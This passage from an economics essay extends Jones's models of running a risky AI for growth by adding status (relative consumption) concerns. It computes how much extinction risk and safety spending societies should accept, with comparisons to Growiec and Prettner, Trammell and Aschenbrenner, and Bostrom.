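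A more natural fix is to add a constant to welfare. Suppose welfare is r instead of r − ½, so that even the person at the bottom is no worse off than if they were dead. The average life is then worth ½ and growth is still worth nothing, so no amount of growth could justify any risk of extinction. The same is true for any positive constant. If only rank mattered, people would either be indifferent between extinction and survival or refuse to risk extinction for any amount of growth. Indifference is inconsistent with the fact that people pay to stay alive.

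### The value of life apart from consumption

A single formula covers all the cases with logarithmic utility in the ratio form. Let a be the value of a year of life apart from consumption. Because log c has no finite value when consumption is zero, a has to be measured at some low baseline, such as $400 a year for everyone. Let k be the logarithm of today's consumption divided by that baseline, which is 4.6 if people consume $40,000. Welfare today is then a + (1 − α)k. Dividing by 1 − α, the value of growth that everyone shares, gives the social value of a life-year:

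k + a/(1 − α).

If a is positive, life would be worth living even if everyone had only the baseline, and a higher α makes survival more valuable relative to growth. If a is zero, α doesn't affect their relative value. If a is negative, life at the baseline is worse than death, perhaps because of hunger and disease, and a higher α makes growth more valuable relative to survival. Trammell's neutral consumption of $1,000 implies an a of about −0.9. But he chose $1,000 as a cautious assumption for estimating how fast welfare has grown, and he offers no evidence that people who live on less would be better off dead.

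The table gives the social value of a life-year, in years of consumption, for different values of a and α. In the bottom row, a changes with α so that the private value of a life-year stays at 6.

| What stays the same as α rises | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| a = 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| a = 1.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Private value of 6 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

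With α = 0, an a of 1.4 matches the observed private value of 6. If α rises to 0.4 while a stays at 1.4, people care more about status but find life apart from consumption as good as before. Their total welfare and the private value of a life-year both fall to 1.4 + 0.6 × 4.6, or 4.2, so they would pay less for their own safety than people do now. The social value of a life-year would still rise, but only to 6.9.

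The calculation is different when an economist revises an estimate of α, because the people and the amount they pay for safety have not changed. If α turns out to be 0.4 instead of 0, less of what they pay can be due to the value of consumption, so a must be larger than the economist thought, at 6 − 0.6 × 4.6 = 3.2. The social value of a life-year is then 10. This calculation is the relevant one when correcting Jones's model for status concerns that people already have.

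The correction's accuracy depends on the VSL it starts from, and people may pay for safety for reasons other than the welfare they expect from living. Trammell mentions the pain of a premature death, religious beliefs about what follows it, a wish to stay alive for others' sake, and mistakes about the size of the risks. Adhami and colleagues add that the extra years measured by the VSL may be worth more than an average year, because people have built up experience and relationships, or less, because their health is worse.

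Suppose that, after allowing for all this, the true private value of a life-year is only 2. With α = 0.4, a is then 2 − 0.6 × 4.6, or about −0.8, so life at $400 a year would be worse than death. The social value of a life-year is 2/0.6 = 3.3, still above the private value. As long as the private value is positive and stays fixed, a higher estimate of α raises the value of survival relative to growth, even when a is negative.

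## How much extinction risk would people who care about status accept for AI growth?

When economists use the VSL to set the zero point, status concerns can raise the value of survival relative to growth enough to reverse a decision about AI. In Jones's simple model (written in 2023, published in a journal in 2024), a society without status concerns runs a dangerous AI for 40 years and accepts a one in three chance of extinction, while the same society with α = 0.4 never switches it on. The decision also depends on how fast the AI makes people richer, how dangerous it is and how the economist chooses the zero point.

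### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's model, a society can run an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate g but brings a risk δ each year of killing everyone. The society chooses only how many years, T, to run it. Consumption per person is then c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant forever. Population size and the discount rate then don't affect the choice of T, because they scale the gains and losses equally.

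One more year of AI costs each person a chance δ of losing welfare u(c), and raises consumption by a proportion g, which is worth g × u′(c)c. The society should continue as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a life-year. If γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, so a society that starts the AI eventually has too much to lose to keep it running.

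Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and tries two values of δ that he calls "completely made up". With δ = 1%, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until the value of a life-year has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. American GDP per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% a year, a 55-fold increase takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

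With γ = 2, the value of a life-year rises much faster and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. The society therefore runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction. With δ = 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is already below the value of a life-year, so the society never uses the AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

The model has no growth without AI, which overstates the AI's benefit. In a forum post that extends the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, consumption grows by 2% a year when the AI is off. In the case that changes most, this reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

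### Adding relative consumption

Searches up to December 2026 found no model of AI growth and extinction risk that includes relative consumption. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, changes how population growth counts, but each person's welfare still depends only on their own consumption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticises models of growth and risk for having only consumption, total utility or survival as their goal. The closest recent work may be *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), which studies who can afford scarce goods in an economy where AI makes most goods cheap while others stay in fixed supply, as high rank does. It does not address extinction risk.

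The results below that involve α are therefore not Jones's, but come from adding relative consumption to his model. In the ratio form with logarithmic utility, welfare when everyone consumes the same amount is

6 + (1 − α) log c,

with today's consumption equal to 1. Another year of AI still puts all of this welfare at risk with probability δ. But the growth it brings is now worth only (1 − α)g. The society should stop when

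welfare = (1 − α)g/δ.

With g/δ = 10 and α = 0.2, the right-hand side is 8. Welfare starts at 6, so 0.8 × log c must equal 2, which means log c = 2.5. At 10% growth a year, this takes 25 years. In general, log c = 10 − 6/(1 − α). With logarithmic utility, the difference form gives the same equation and therefore the same running times.

For γ = 2, welfare under the ratio form is 7 − 1/c^(1−α), and the society stops when c^(1−α) = (1 + 10(1 − α))/7. The table gives the results for both curvatures.

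| α | Social value of a life-year today | Years of AI (γ = 1) | Final consumption (γ = 1) | Extinction risk (γ = 1) | Years of AI (γ = 2) | Extinction risk (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 33 | 28 times | 28% | 4.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 25 | 12 times | 22% | 3.1 | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 14 | 4 times | 13% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 0 | same as today | 0% | 0 | 0% |

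Ignoring status when deciding how long to run the AI can leave a society with lower expected welfare than if it had never used AI. With logarithmic utility and α = 0.3, a society that followed Jones's original advice would run the AI for 40 years. Survivors would have a welfare of 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8, but the chance of surviving would be only 67%, so expected welfare would be 5.9, compared with 6 without the AI. Running the AI for the optimal 14 years would raise expected welfare only to about 6.07.

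These calculations assume that everyone shares the growth. Suppose instead that one person owned the AI and kept all the extra consumption, and that average consumption did not change. The owner's welfare would be 6 + log c whatever α was, so the owner would want to run the AI for 40 years. With α = 0.4, people who shared the growth equally would not want to run it at all. Jones already sees a conflict between private and public interests, and in an interview with Gilson (2026) he compares the race between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, because each may expect the others to continue even if it slows down. Status concerns widen the gap between what the owners gain from a race and what everyone would gain from the same growth.

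### When status concerns rule out AI

The society should never start the AI if a life-year today is already worth more than g/δ. With status concerns, the social value of a life-year today is v/(1 − α), so the cut-off is where v/(1 − α) = g/δ, or

α = 1 − δv/g.

With Jones's numbers, this is 1 − 0.01 × 6/0.10 = 0.4. Curvature does not appear in the formula. It affects how quickly the value of a life-year rises once people get richer, but the decision to start depends only on its value today, and the VSL fixes that. The table shows this, since both running times reach zero at α = 0.4. (If γ were below 1, the value of a life-year could fall as people got richer, and a long run might be worthwhile even if a short one was not.)

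The cut-off is sensitive to all three of its inputs. With an annual risk of 0.5% instead of 1%, the cut-off would be 0.7, and with a risk of 1.5% it would be 0.1. At 2% it is negative, which is why Jones's society never uses the AI even without status concerns. Growth of 30% a year with a 1% risk would raise the cut-off to 0.8. Using the lower value of a life-year implied by Adhami and colleagues' figures, 4.87, would make it 0.51.

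Goulder and Wendner's range for α, 0.2 to 0.4, does not exceed Jones's cut-off of 0.4, but the survey average of around 0.5 does. So at a 1% annual risk, whether society would run AI for a long time or not at all depends on which estimate is right. At γ = 2, the estimate matters much less, because even a society without status concerns would stop after 4.5 years.

### The same model with neutral consumption

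The effect of α disappears if the economist sets the zero point by neutral consumption instead, at $400 a year for everyone. With logarithmic utility and c in dollars, the stopping rule becomes

(1 − α) log(c/400) = (1 − α) × 10.

The factor 1 − α cancels, so the society accepts the same 42% risk of extinction at every α. A life-year is worth 4.6 today, so the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 5.4 before the society stops the AI. That takes 54 years, by which time consumption is about 220 times today's level.

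The acceptable risk is above Jones's 33% because the value of a life-year starts at 4.6 instead of 6, not because people care about status. When δ = 2%, the lower starting value also leads the society to use the AI for about four years, with an 8% risk, whereas Jones's society would not use it at all.

With α = 0.4, however, people in this version would pay less than half as much for their own safety as Americans do, so anyone who trusts the VSL should prefer the results in the table to the 42%. The case for the 42% is stronger if you doubt that the VSL measures the value of being alive.

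### A single gamble for tenfold consumption

AI may not come with a switch that a society can turn off after a few years. Suppose that people have to decide once, and that success would multiply everyone's consumption by ten while failure would kill everyone. The highest acceptable risk is the one that makes expected welfare equal to welfare today:

risk = 1 − (welfare today)/(welfare with ten times the consumption).

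With logarithmic utility and no status concerns (α = 0), a tenfold rise in consumption would raise welfare from 6 to 6 + log 10, or about 8.3, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 28%. With α = 0.5, welfare would rise only to 7.15, and the limit would fall to 16%. These limits are consistent with the earlier model, in which consumption takes 23 years to grow tenfold and the extinction risk over that period is 21%, which is acceptable with α = 0 but not with α = 0.5.

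With γ = 2 and α = 0, welfare would rise from 6 to 6.9, and the acceptable risk is 13%. With α = 0.5 in the ratio form, welfare would rise to only 7 − 1/√10, or 6.68, and the acceptable risk falls to 10%. This fall is smaller because the ratio form also reduces curvature for society as a whole. Status concerns halve the value of the first few percent of growth, but they reduce the value of later growth by less, and welfare still approaches the same ceiling of 7.

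The difference form does not reduce curvature in this way. When it is calibrated to match the VSL, welfare with γ = 2 and α = 0.5 is proportional to 13 − 1/c, so tenfold consumption would raise it from 12 to 12.9. The acceptable risk is therefore 7%, about half the original 13%. Survey estimates of α are similar in both forms, so they provide little evidence about which figure is better.

People who care about status should still accept some gambles. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, people with logarithmic utility should accept the gamble for tenfold consumption unless α is above 0.86. With γ = 2, the limit for α is 0.84 in the ratio form and 0.65 in the difference form. At 10%, the limit falls to 0.71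 with logarithmic utility, and to 0.52 in the ratio form and 0.26 in the difference form with γ = 2. So moderate status concerns can change the decision if the true risk is near 10% and utility is strongly curved, but they would have to be much stronger to change it at 5%.

### What to spend on making AI safer

In the same paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. He calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

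The full model also allows for how much risk the money would remove. People choose how much of their income to spend on safety before a one-time danger arrives. If s is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For the last term, Jones divides a VSL of $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000 a year, which makes a person's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

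The 180 is a private value, so it becomes 180/(1 − α) for spending that everyone shares. With α = 0.4, it is 300, which raises the 1.8% to 3%.

Jones's main estimate is that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which is much higher than 1.8%. He assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Raising the VSL from $10 million to $15 million increases his estimate to 20.2%. This change has almost the same effect as dividing by 1 − α when α is one third.

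With α = 0.4, solving his equation again gives about 21% in the difference form and 22% in the ratio form. Spending rises by less than two thirds because each further dollar removes less risk and people have less consumption left to give up.

The correction matters most where Jones finds that spending falls just short of being worthwhile. If people could eliminate only a tenth of the risk instead of half, optimal spending in his model would be zero. With α = 0.4, it would be about 4% of GDP.

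Jones's numbers for the risk and for the effectiveness of spending are guesses, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Dividing by 1 − α would make some of these zero shares positive, but not those in simulations where nothing can reduce the risk.

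These estimates leave out the value of future generations. When Jones gives some weight to a future population the size of today's, the value at stake triples and his main estimate rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Status concerns would have the same effect if α were about two thirds.

Jones's practical advice is more modest than his estimates. In his August 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) describes spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, as straightforward to justify. He told Gilson that the right amount was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. His case for such sums holds without the correction for status, and the correction strengthens it. If neutral consumption fixed the zero point instead, α would cancel under logarithmic utility, as it does in the choice of how long to run the AI.

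### A planner who puts the zero point at subsistence

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk people should accept and how much they should pay to avoid it. ("p(doom)" commonly means the probability that AI will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.) They have a benevolent planner choose between a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and one where AI takes over economic decisions and growth may reach 30%.

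The VSL plays no part in their utility function,

u = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ).

C is consumption divided by the minimum that keeps a person alive, so welfare is zero at subsistence. In the preferred case, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% in exchange for growth of 30% a year. With logarithmic utility, the limit would be 45%.

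The first figure is so low because people in the model are already close to the ceiling on welfare. Growiec and Prettner do not report the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence, but their results for logarithmic utility imply that it is about 47,000. If people consume $40,000 a year, subsistence is less than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, welfare today is 2 − 2/√47,000, or 1.99, and the ceiling is 2. A life-year is then worth about 430 years of consumption, around 70 times what Jones infers from Americans' choices.

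One can keep their growth rates, discount rate and curvature and set the zero point by the VSL instead. With today's consumption equal to 1, the function 8 − 2/√c makes a life-year worth 6. Adding up discounted welfare over all future years gives

- 8/0.03 − 2/(0.03 + 0.5 × 0.0175) = 215.1 without the takeover, and
- 8/0.03 − 2/(0.03 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 255.6 with it.

The acceptable risk is 1 − 215.1/255.6, or 16%, instead of 0.28%.

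Status concerns make much less difference than this. With α = 0.4, the ratio form replaces √c with c^0.3, so the two totals become 209.9 and 250.0, and the acceptable risk is still 16%. In this form, comparison with others does not lower the ceiling, and growth of 30% a year soon takes people close to it. Comparison also makes the ordinary growth they would have without AI less valuable. In the difference form, welfare is proportional to 12 − 2/√c, and the acceptable risk falls to 10%.

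If the zero point stays at subsistence, status concerns can even raise the acceptable risk. In the ratio form with α = 0.4, the exponent on C in the planner's function changes from −0.5 to −0.3. This puts people further from the ceiling, so they have more to gain from growth and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 2.4%. In the difference form, the acceptable risk stays at 0.28%, provided life is still just worth living when everyone is at subsistence. With logarithmic utility, it stays at 45% in both forms.

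For their second question, Growiec and Prettner report results only for logarithmic utility, because with higher curvature the planner would reject the AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. With logarithmic utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is far more than Jones's 15.8%, partly because it is the most they should give up to remove the whole risk, while Jones's figure is the best amount to spend when each dollar removes only a little of it. The 87.5% also reflects the loss of a future in which consumption grows by 30% a year forever.

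There is no VSL in this figure to divide by 1 − α, and α cancels if the zero point stays at subsistence. If the VSL fixes the zero point, the share of consumption that people would keep is

e^(−0.1 × (6/(1 − α) + 0.30/0.03)).

Without status concerns, they would keep 20% and give up 80%. With α = 0.4, they would keep 14% and give up 86%, close to the original figure. Most of the willingness to pay exists even without status concerns, because half or more of the exponent comes from future growth, and α does not change that part.

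## Do enormous gains, longer lives or rising incomes change the answer?

AI might raise consumption far more than tenfold, it might lengthen lives, and it might arrive in a world much richer than today's. Status concerns affect the gamble differently in each case. As before, the figures that involve α come from adding relative consumption to the published models.

### Unlimited consumption

In the most extreme case, a singularity, AI makes consumption infinite. With logarithmic utility, welfare then becomes infinite too, so people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, but it still holds with status concerns, which only raise the growth needed to justify a given risk. Consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to justify a 50% risk if α = 0, and about 22,000-fold if α = 0.4.

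With γ = 2, welfare is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so the highest risk worth taking, even for infinite consumption, is 1 in 7, or 14%. Jones's limit is half that, 7.1%, because people in his more detailed model can expect growth of 2% a year without AI and so have less to gain from it. Growth of 10% a year would justify a risk of 4.9%. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024) that such growth would make everyone "as rich as Bill Gates" and be "just as good as a singularity".

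In the ratio form, status concerns don't lower the 1 in 7, even though no one would gain Gates's rank if everyone were as rich as he is. When everyone consumes the same amount, c, welfare is 7 − 1/c^(1−α), which is 6 today and approaches 7 as c grows, for any α below 1. Stronger status concerns only slow the approach. To get halfway from 6 to 7, consumption has to double if α = 0 and quadruple if α = 0.5.

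In the difference form, the limit falls to (1 − α)/(7 − α). With α = 0.5, welfare is proportional to 13 − 1/c. It rises from 12 to at most 13, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

The difference and ratio forms give different results because, as in the gamble for tenfold consumption, only the ratio form reduces curvature for society as a whole. Leaving out ordinary growth, Jones's formula for the limit is 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v). When everyone shares the growth, v is 6/(1 − α) in both forms, and γ must be the social curvature, which applies when everyone's consumption rises together. This curvature stays at 2 in the difference form but falls to 2 − α in the ratio form, where it offsets the higher v exactly and keeps (γ − 1)v at 6.

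The 7.7% depends on what economists mean by a curvature of 2. With α = 0.5, a person who consumes $40,000 among equals has an effective consumption of $20,000 in the difference form. If only they lose $400, their consumption falls by 1% but their effective consumption falls by 2%, so their aversion to private gambles is twice γ. In Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's example, which also uses α = 0.5, a private curvature of 2 means a social curvature of only 1, which is logarithmic utility and has no upper bound.

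The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption, assuming no growth without AI and a private value of 6 for a life-year.

| Curvature assumed to be 2 | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private curvature, ratio form | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Social curvature, either form | 14% | 12% | 9% | 7.7% |
| Private curvature, difference form | 14% | 18% | 33% | any risk below 100% |

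Status concerns can therefore lower the limit, leave it unchanged or remove it. The ratio and difference forms agree once the social curvature is known, so the choice between them matters less than it first appears. We can infer that curvature from how the value of life changes as whole countries get richer, but not from private gambles.

### Why richer societies pay more for safety

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, asked whether a society should keep innovating if each new idea carries a small risk of disaster. In the simplest version, which Jones calls Russian roulette, each generation chooses whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a proportion g, but with probability π it kills everyone in that generation. To a close approximation, research is worthwhile as long as

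g > (π / (1 − π)) × v(c),

where v(c) is again the value of a life-year. If γ is 1 or more, v eventually gets so high that even a small π is too much, and growth stops. If γ is below 1, v settles at a constant, so research can continue forever. Jones (2010) explained the reason in an early draft with an example about food. Someone who already has sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack gains little from having it for breakfast too, but gains a lot from another day on which to eat so well.

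Research can also save lives, so the 2013 paper adds a second model in which scientists work either on consumer goods or on safety and medicine. Consumption growth no longer stops, but it may slow, for example from 4% a year to 1%, as scientists and workers move into saving lives. Growth slows this way if γ exceeds 1 + β, where β is the percentage by which mortality falls when spending on saving lives rises by 1%. Jones's estimates of β range from 0.10 to about 0.29, so a γ above 1.3 would be enough.

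Research has shifted toward health, as the model predicts. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. The share of American patents for medical equipment and drugs rose from around 4% in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. Jones concedes that other causes could explain these trends, such as whatever has raised health spending generally.

Changes in the value of life over time provide more direct evidence. Jones cites two studies, one by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn and the other by James Hammitt and colleagues, which found that the value of life rose roughly twice as fast as income. In a review of estimates from many studies, Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found that it rose more slowly than income.

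These studies help to settle the curvature. If α is constant, a 1% rise in everyone's income should raise the dollar value of a life-year by a percentage equal to the social curvature plus the reciprocal of the social value of a life-year. If this sum is 2, as the first two studies suggest, the social curvature today is about 1.8 with α = 0 and 1.9 with α = 0.4. The highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption then equals the same reciprocal, which is 1 in 6 without status concerns and 1 in 10 with α = 0.4, a fall of 40%.

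The studies of change over time support the view that status concerns lower the limit. Viscusi and Aldy's result would instead imply a social curvature below 1, no ceiling on welfare, and no limit on the risk worth taking for infinite consumption. The studies over time are more relevant here because they follow societies as they grow, but there are only two, and Jones calls direct evidence on this point surprisingly hard to find.

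### When status concerns make a rich society less cautious

If economists instead hold private curvature at 2 and use the ratio form, status concerns make today's society more cautious but a much richer one less so. Without status concerns, the value of a life-year at consumption c is 7c − 1, where today's consumption is 1. With α = 0.4, its social value is

(7c^0.6 − 1) / 0.6.

These two values are 6 and 10 today, and 34 and 29 at five times today's consumption. The first overtakes the second when consumption reaches about 3.3 times today's level, which would take 60 years at 2% growth and 12 years at 10%.

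The reversal can change how long a society should run a dangerous AI. In Jones's simple model, if growth is 10% a year and the annual risk of extinction is 0.3%, a society without status concerns should run the AI for 16 years and accept a total risk of 4.7%. A society with status concerns (α = 0.4) should run it for 18 years and accept 5.3%. The reversal appears only when the annual risk is below about 0.45%. At higher risks, both societies stop before the crossing, and the one with status concerns stops first.

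The crossing doesn't occur with logarithmic utility, because the social value of a life-year with α = 0.4 stays 4 above the standard value however rich people get. It also doesn't occur in the difference form if social curvature is 2, where the value at five times today's consumption is 54 instead of 34. The estimates based on the value of life doubling its lead over income don't produce a crossing either. One common way to model status does produce a crossing, but the better evidence on curvature counts against it.

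Johansson-Stenman and Sterner found the same effect in work on discount rates. The social discount rate measures how much value an extra dollar for everyone loses with each year of delay. Economists often estimate it with a rule named after Frank Ramsey, which multiplies the growth rate by private curvature and then adds people's impatience. Martin Weitzman discussed a case with impatience of 2%, growth of 2% and a curvature of 2, which gives a Ramsey rate of 6%. With α = 0.5, Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's formulas give a social rate of 5% in the ratio form and 4% in the difference form.

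They prove that the social rate is below the Ramsey rate whenever consumption is growing and preferences meet two conditions, one of which may hold only weakly. People must dislike uncertainty about what others will consume, and they must need ever larger increases in their own consumption to make up for each further rise in others' consumption. The social rate is lower because growth reduces the value of a shared dollar more slowly than that of a private one. This is a reason to invest more in the distant future, as climate policy does. In Jones's gamble, the same slower decline gives a society that is already rich more reason to keep growing.

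All this assumes that α stays constant. If it rises with income, a growing share of the value of each extra dollar comes from comparison with others, and the value of further growth falls faster. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that the social discount rate is then higher than the private rate that savers use, but still below the Ramsey rate under the conditions above. They think the evidence is inconclusive but suggests that α rises with income. But Omer Moav and Zvika Neeman have argued that poor people may sometimes care especially strongly about status.

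A modest rise in α would undo the reversal. At five times today's consumption, the private value of a life-year in the ratio form is 17.4. If that stayed the same, raising α from 0.4 to 0.49 would return the social value to 34. With logarithmic utility the effect is larger. If α rose steadily from 0.4 today to 0.6 at five times today's consumption, a life-year would then be worth 17 years of consumption, compared with 11.6 if α stayed at 0.4 and 7.6 without status concerns.

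### Growth that makes the world safer

In Jones's simple model of AI, stopping growth also stops the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies a world in which dangerous technology already exists, so the danger remains even if growth stops. Nuclear weapons, for example, would still be a threat if no one invented anything else. A society in this position can reduce the total risk by moving quickly to a safer state.

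In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. At first, people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up nothing and the annual risk rises with technology. Later, people have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so spending on safety rises and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality would rise and then fall as countries developed.

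In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and today's risk is about 0.1% a year. The risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. Jumping ahead ten years in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the planner never cuts the risk fast enough, and the small annual risks eventually add up to certain catastrophe. If the planner takes comparison into account, social curvature takes the place of γ. In the ratio form with α = 0.4, a γ of 1.5 gives a social curvature of 1.3. Indefinite survival is still possible, but in the long run the annual risk falls by 0.26% a year instead of 0.4%. In the difference form, a private curvature of 1.5 would give a social curvature of 0.9, and indefinite survival would be impossible.

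Status concerns raise the value of safety today, but they may also make that value grow more slowly. They therefore don't guarantee that a richer society will keep itself safe.

Status concerns do little to weaken the case for growth that reduces risk, because its benefit is survival rather than consumption. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Up to that rate, society doesn't have to choose between consumption and survival. But the argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If developing each technology carries a fixed risk, doing so sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while never doing so would reduce it. The risk from AI may be of this kind.

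### Longer lives

An AI that can speed up growth fivefold may also be able to cure cancer and heart disease. In Jones's richer model, people decide once whether to adopt an AI that brings growth of 10% a year and an immediate risk of killing everyone. If the AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3.

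The rise is so large because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds little as welfare nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year that extinction would take away. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, apart from the risk of death. If consumption stays constant, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times, a year's welfare at a death rate of 1%, and 1/0.015, or about 67 times, at a death rate of 0.5%. The acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

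This 25% doesn't depend on α, γ or the VSL, because a year's welfare appears on both sides and cancels. It requires only that life is worth living. Status concerns would reduce it if people valued longevity mainly as a way of outliving others, but there is little sign that they do.

The next table shows the highest acceptable risk when relative consumption is added to Jones's richer model with γ = 2. In the difference form, γ applies to effective consumption, so social curvature is 2.

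| What the AI brings | α = 0 | α = 0.4, ratio form | α = 0.4, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Half the mortality, ordinary 2% growth | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.5% |
| Half the mortality and 10% growth | 29.0% | 29.7% | 27.6% |

In the difference form, status concerns cut the risk that growth alone can justify by more than a third, but they barely change the acceptable risk in the cases with lower mortality. In the ratio form, they slightly raise the acceptable risk, because they also reduce the value of the ordinary growth people would have without AI.

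With logarithmic utility, consumption still matters a great deal, so status concerns have a larger effect. An AI that brings only 10% growth would justify a risk of 36% with α = 0 and 27% with α = 0.4. If it also halved mortality, the figures would be 59% and 50%.

For someone who cares about status, the main argument for taking the gamble should therefore be better medicine. Status concerns reduce the value of getting rich when everyone else does too, but being cured of cancer is worth no less when other patients are also cured.

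But the medical argument depends on the dangerous AI being the only way to get the medicine. Suppose people could halve mortality with no extinction risk by waiting 20 years. With constant consumption and Jones's discount rate, waiting would give them a future worth about 61 years of today's welfare, compared with 67 if they got the medicine now. The risk worth taking to avoid the wait would fall from 25% to 8%. α doesn't affect this figure either.

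### Waiting for a safer AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest form of the medical argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks developing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die of something without it.

Bostrom assumes that people have on average 40 more years to live. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

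This calculation doesn't include consumption. When Bostrom adds a better quality of life, it makes little difference because the effect levels off. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 97% limit would rise to 98.6%. If that whole improvement came from consumption and status concerns removed 40% of it, the limit would still be 98.2%. Status concerns matter more if the medical gains are small. If the launch added only 20 years of life and life were twice as good as now, the limit would be 67%, and the same 40% reduction would lower it to 58%.

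The 97% is much more sensitive to how people value distant years. Bostrom also uses a discount rate of 3% a year, and applying it to this comparison lowers the limit to about 44%. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although their life expectancy would be the same either way. He represents this reluctance with a mildly curved function for years of life (curvature 0.26), which without discounting would lower the 97% only to 93%.

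Most of the paper is about when, rather than whether, to launch the AI. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in his models the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

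Medical progress would make people more willing to wait for superintelligence. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch it. That wait would then carry about as much risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. AI built specifically for medicine might slow aging this much, though Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more likely if superintelligence is still decades away.

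Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more reason than others to want an early launch. Status concerns don't weaken this reason for the old and the sick, but they might for the poor, if part of what makes poverty bad is having less than others and everyone's consumption rises in proportion.

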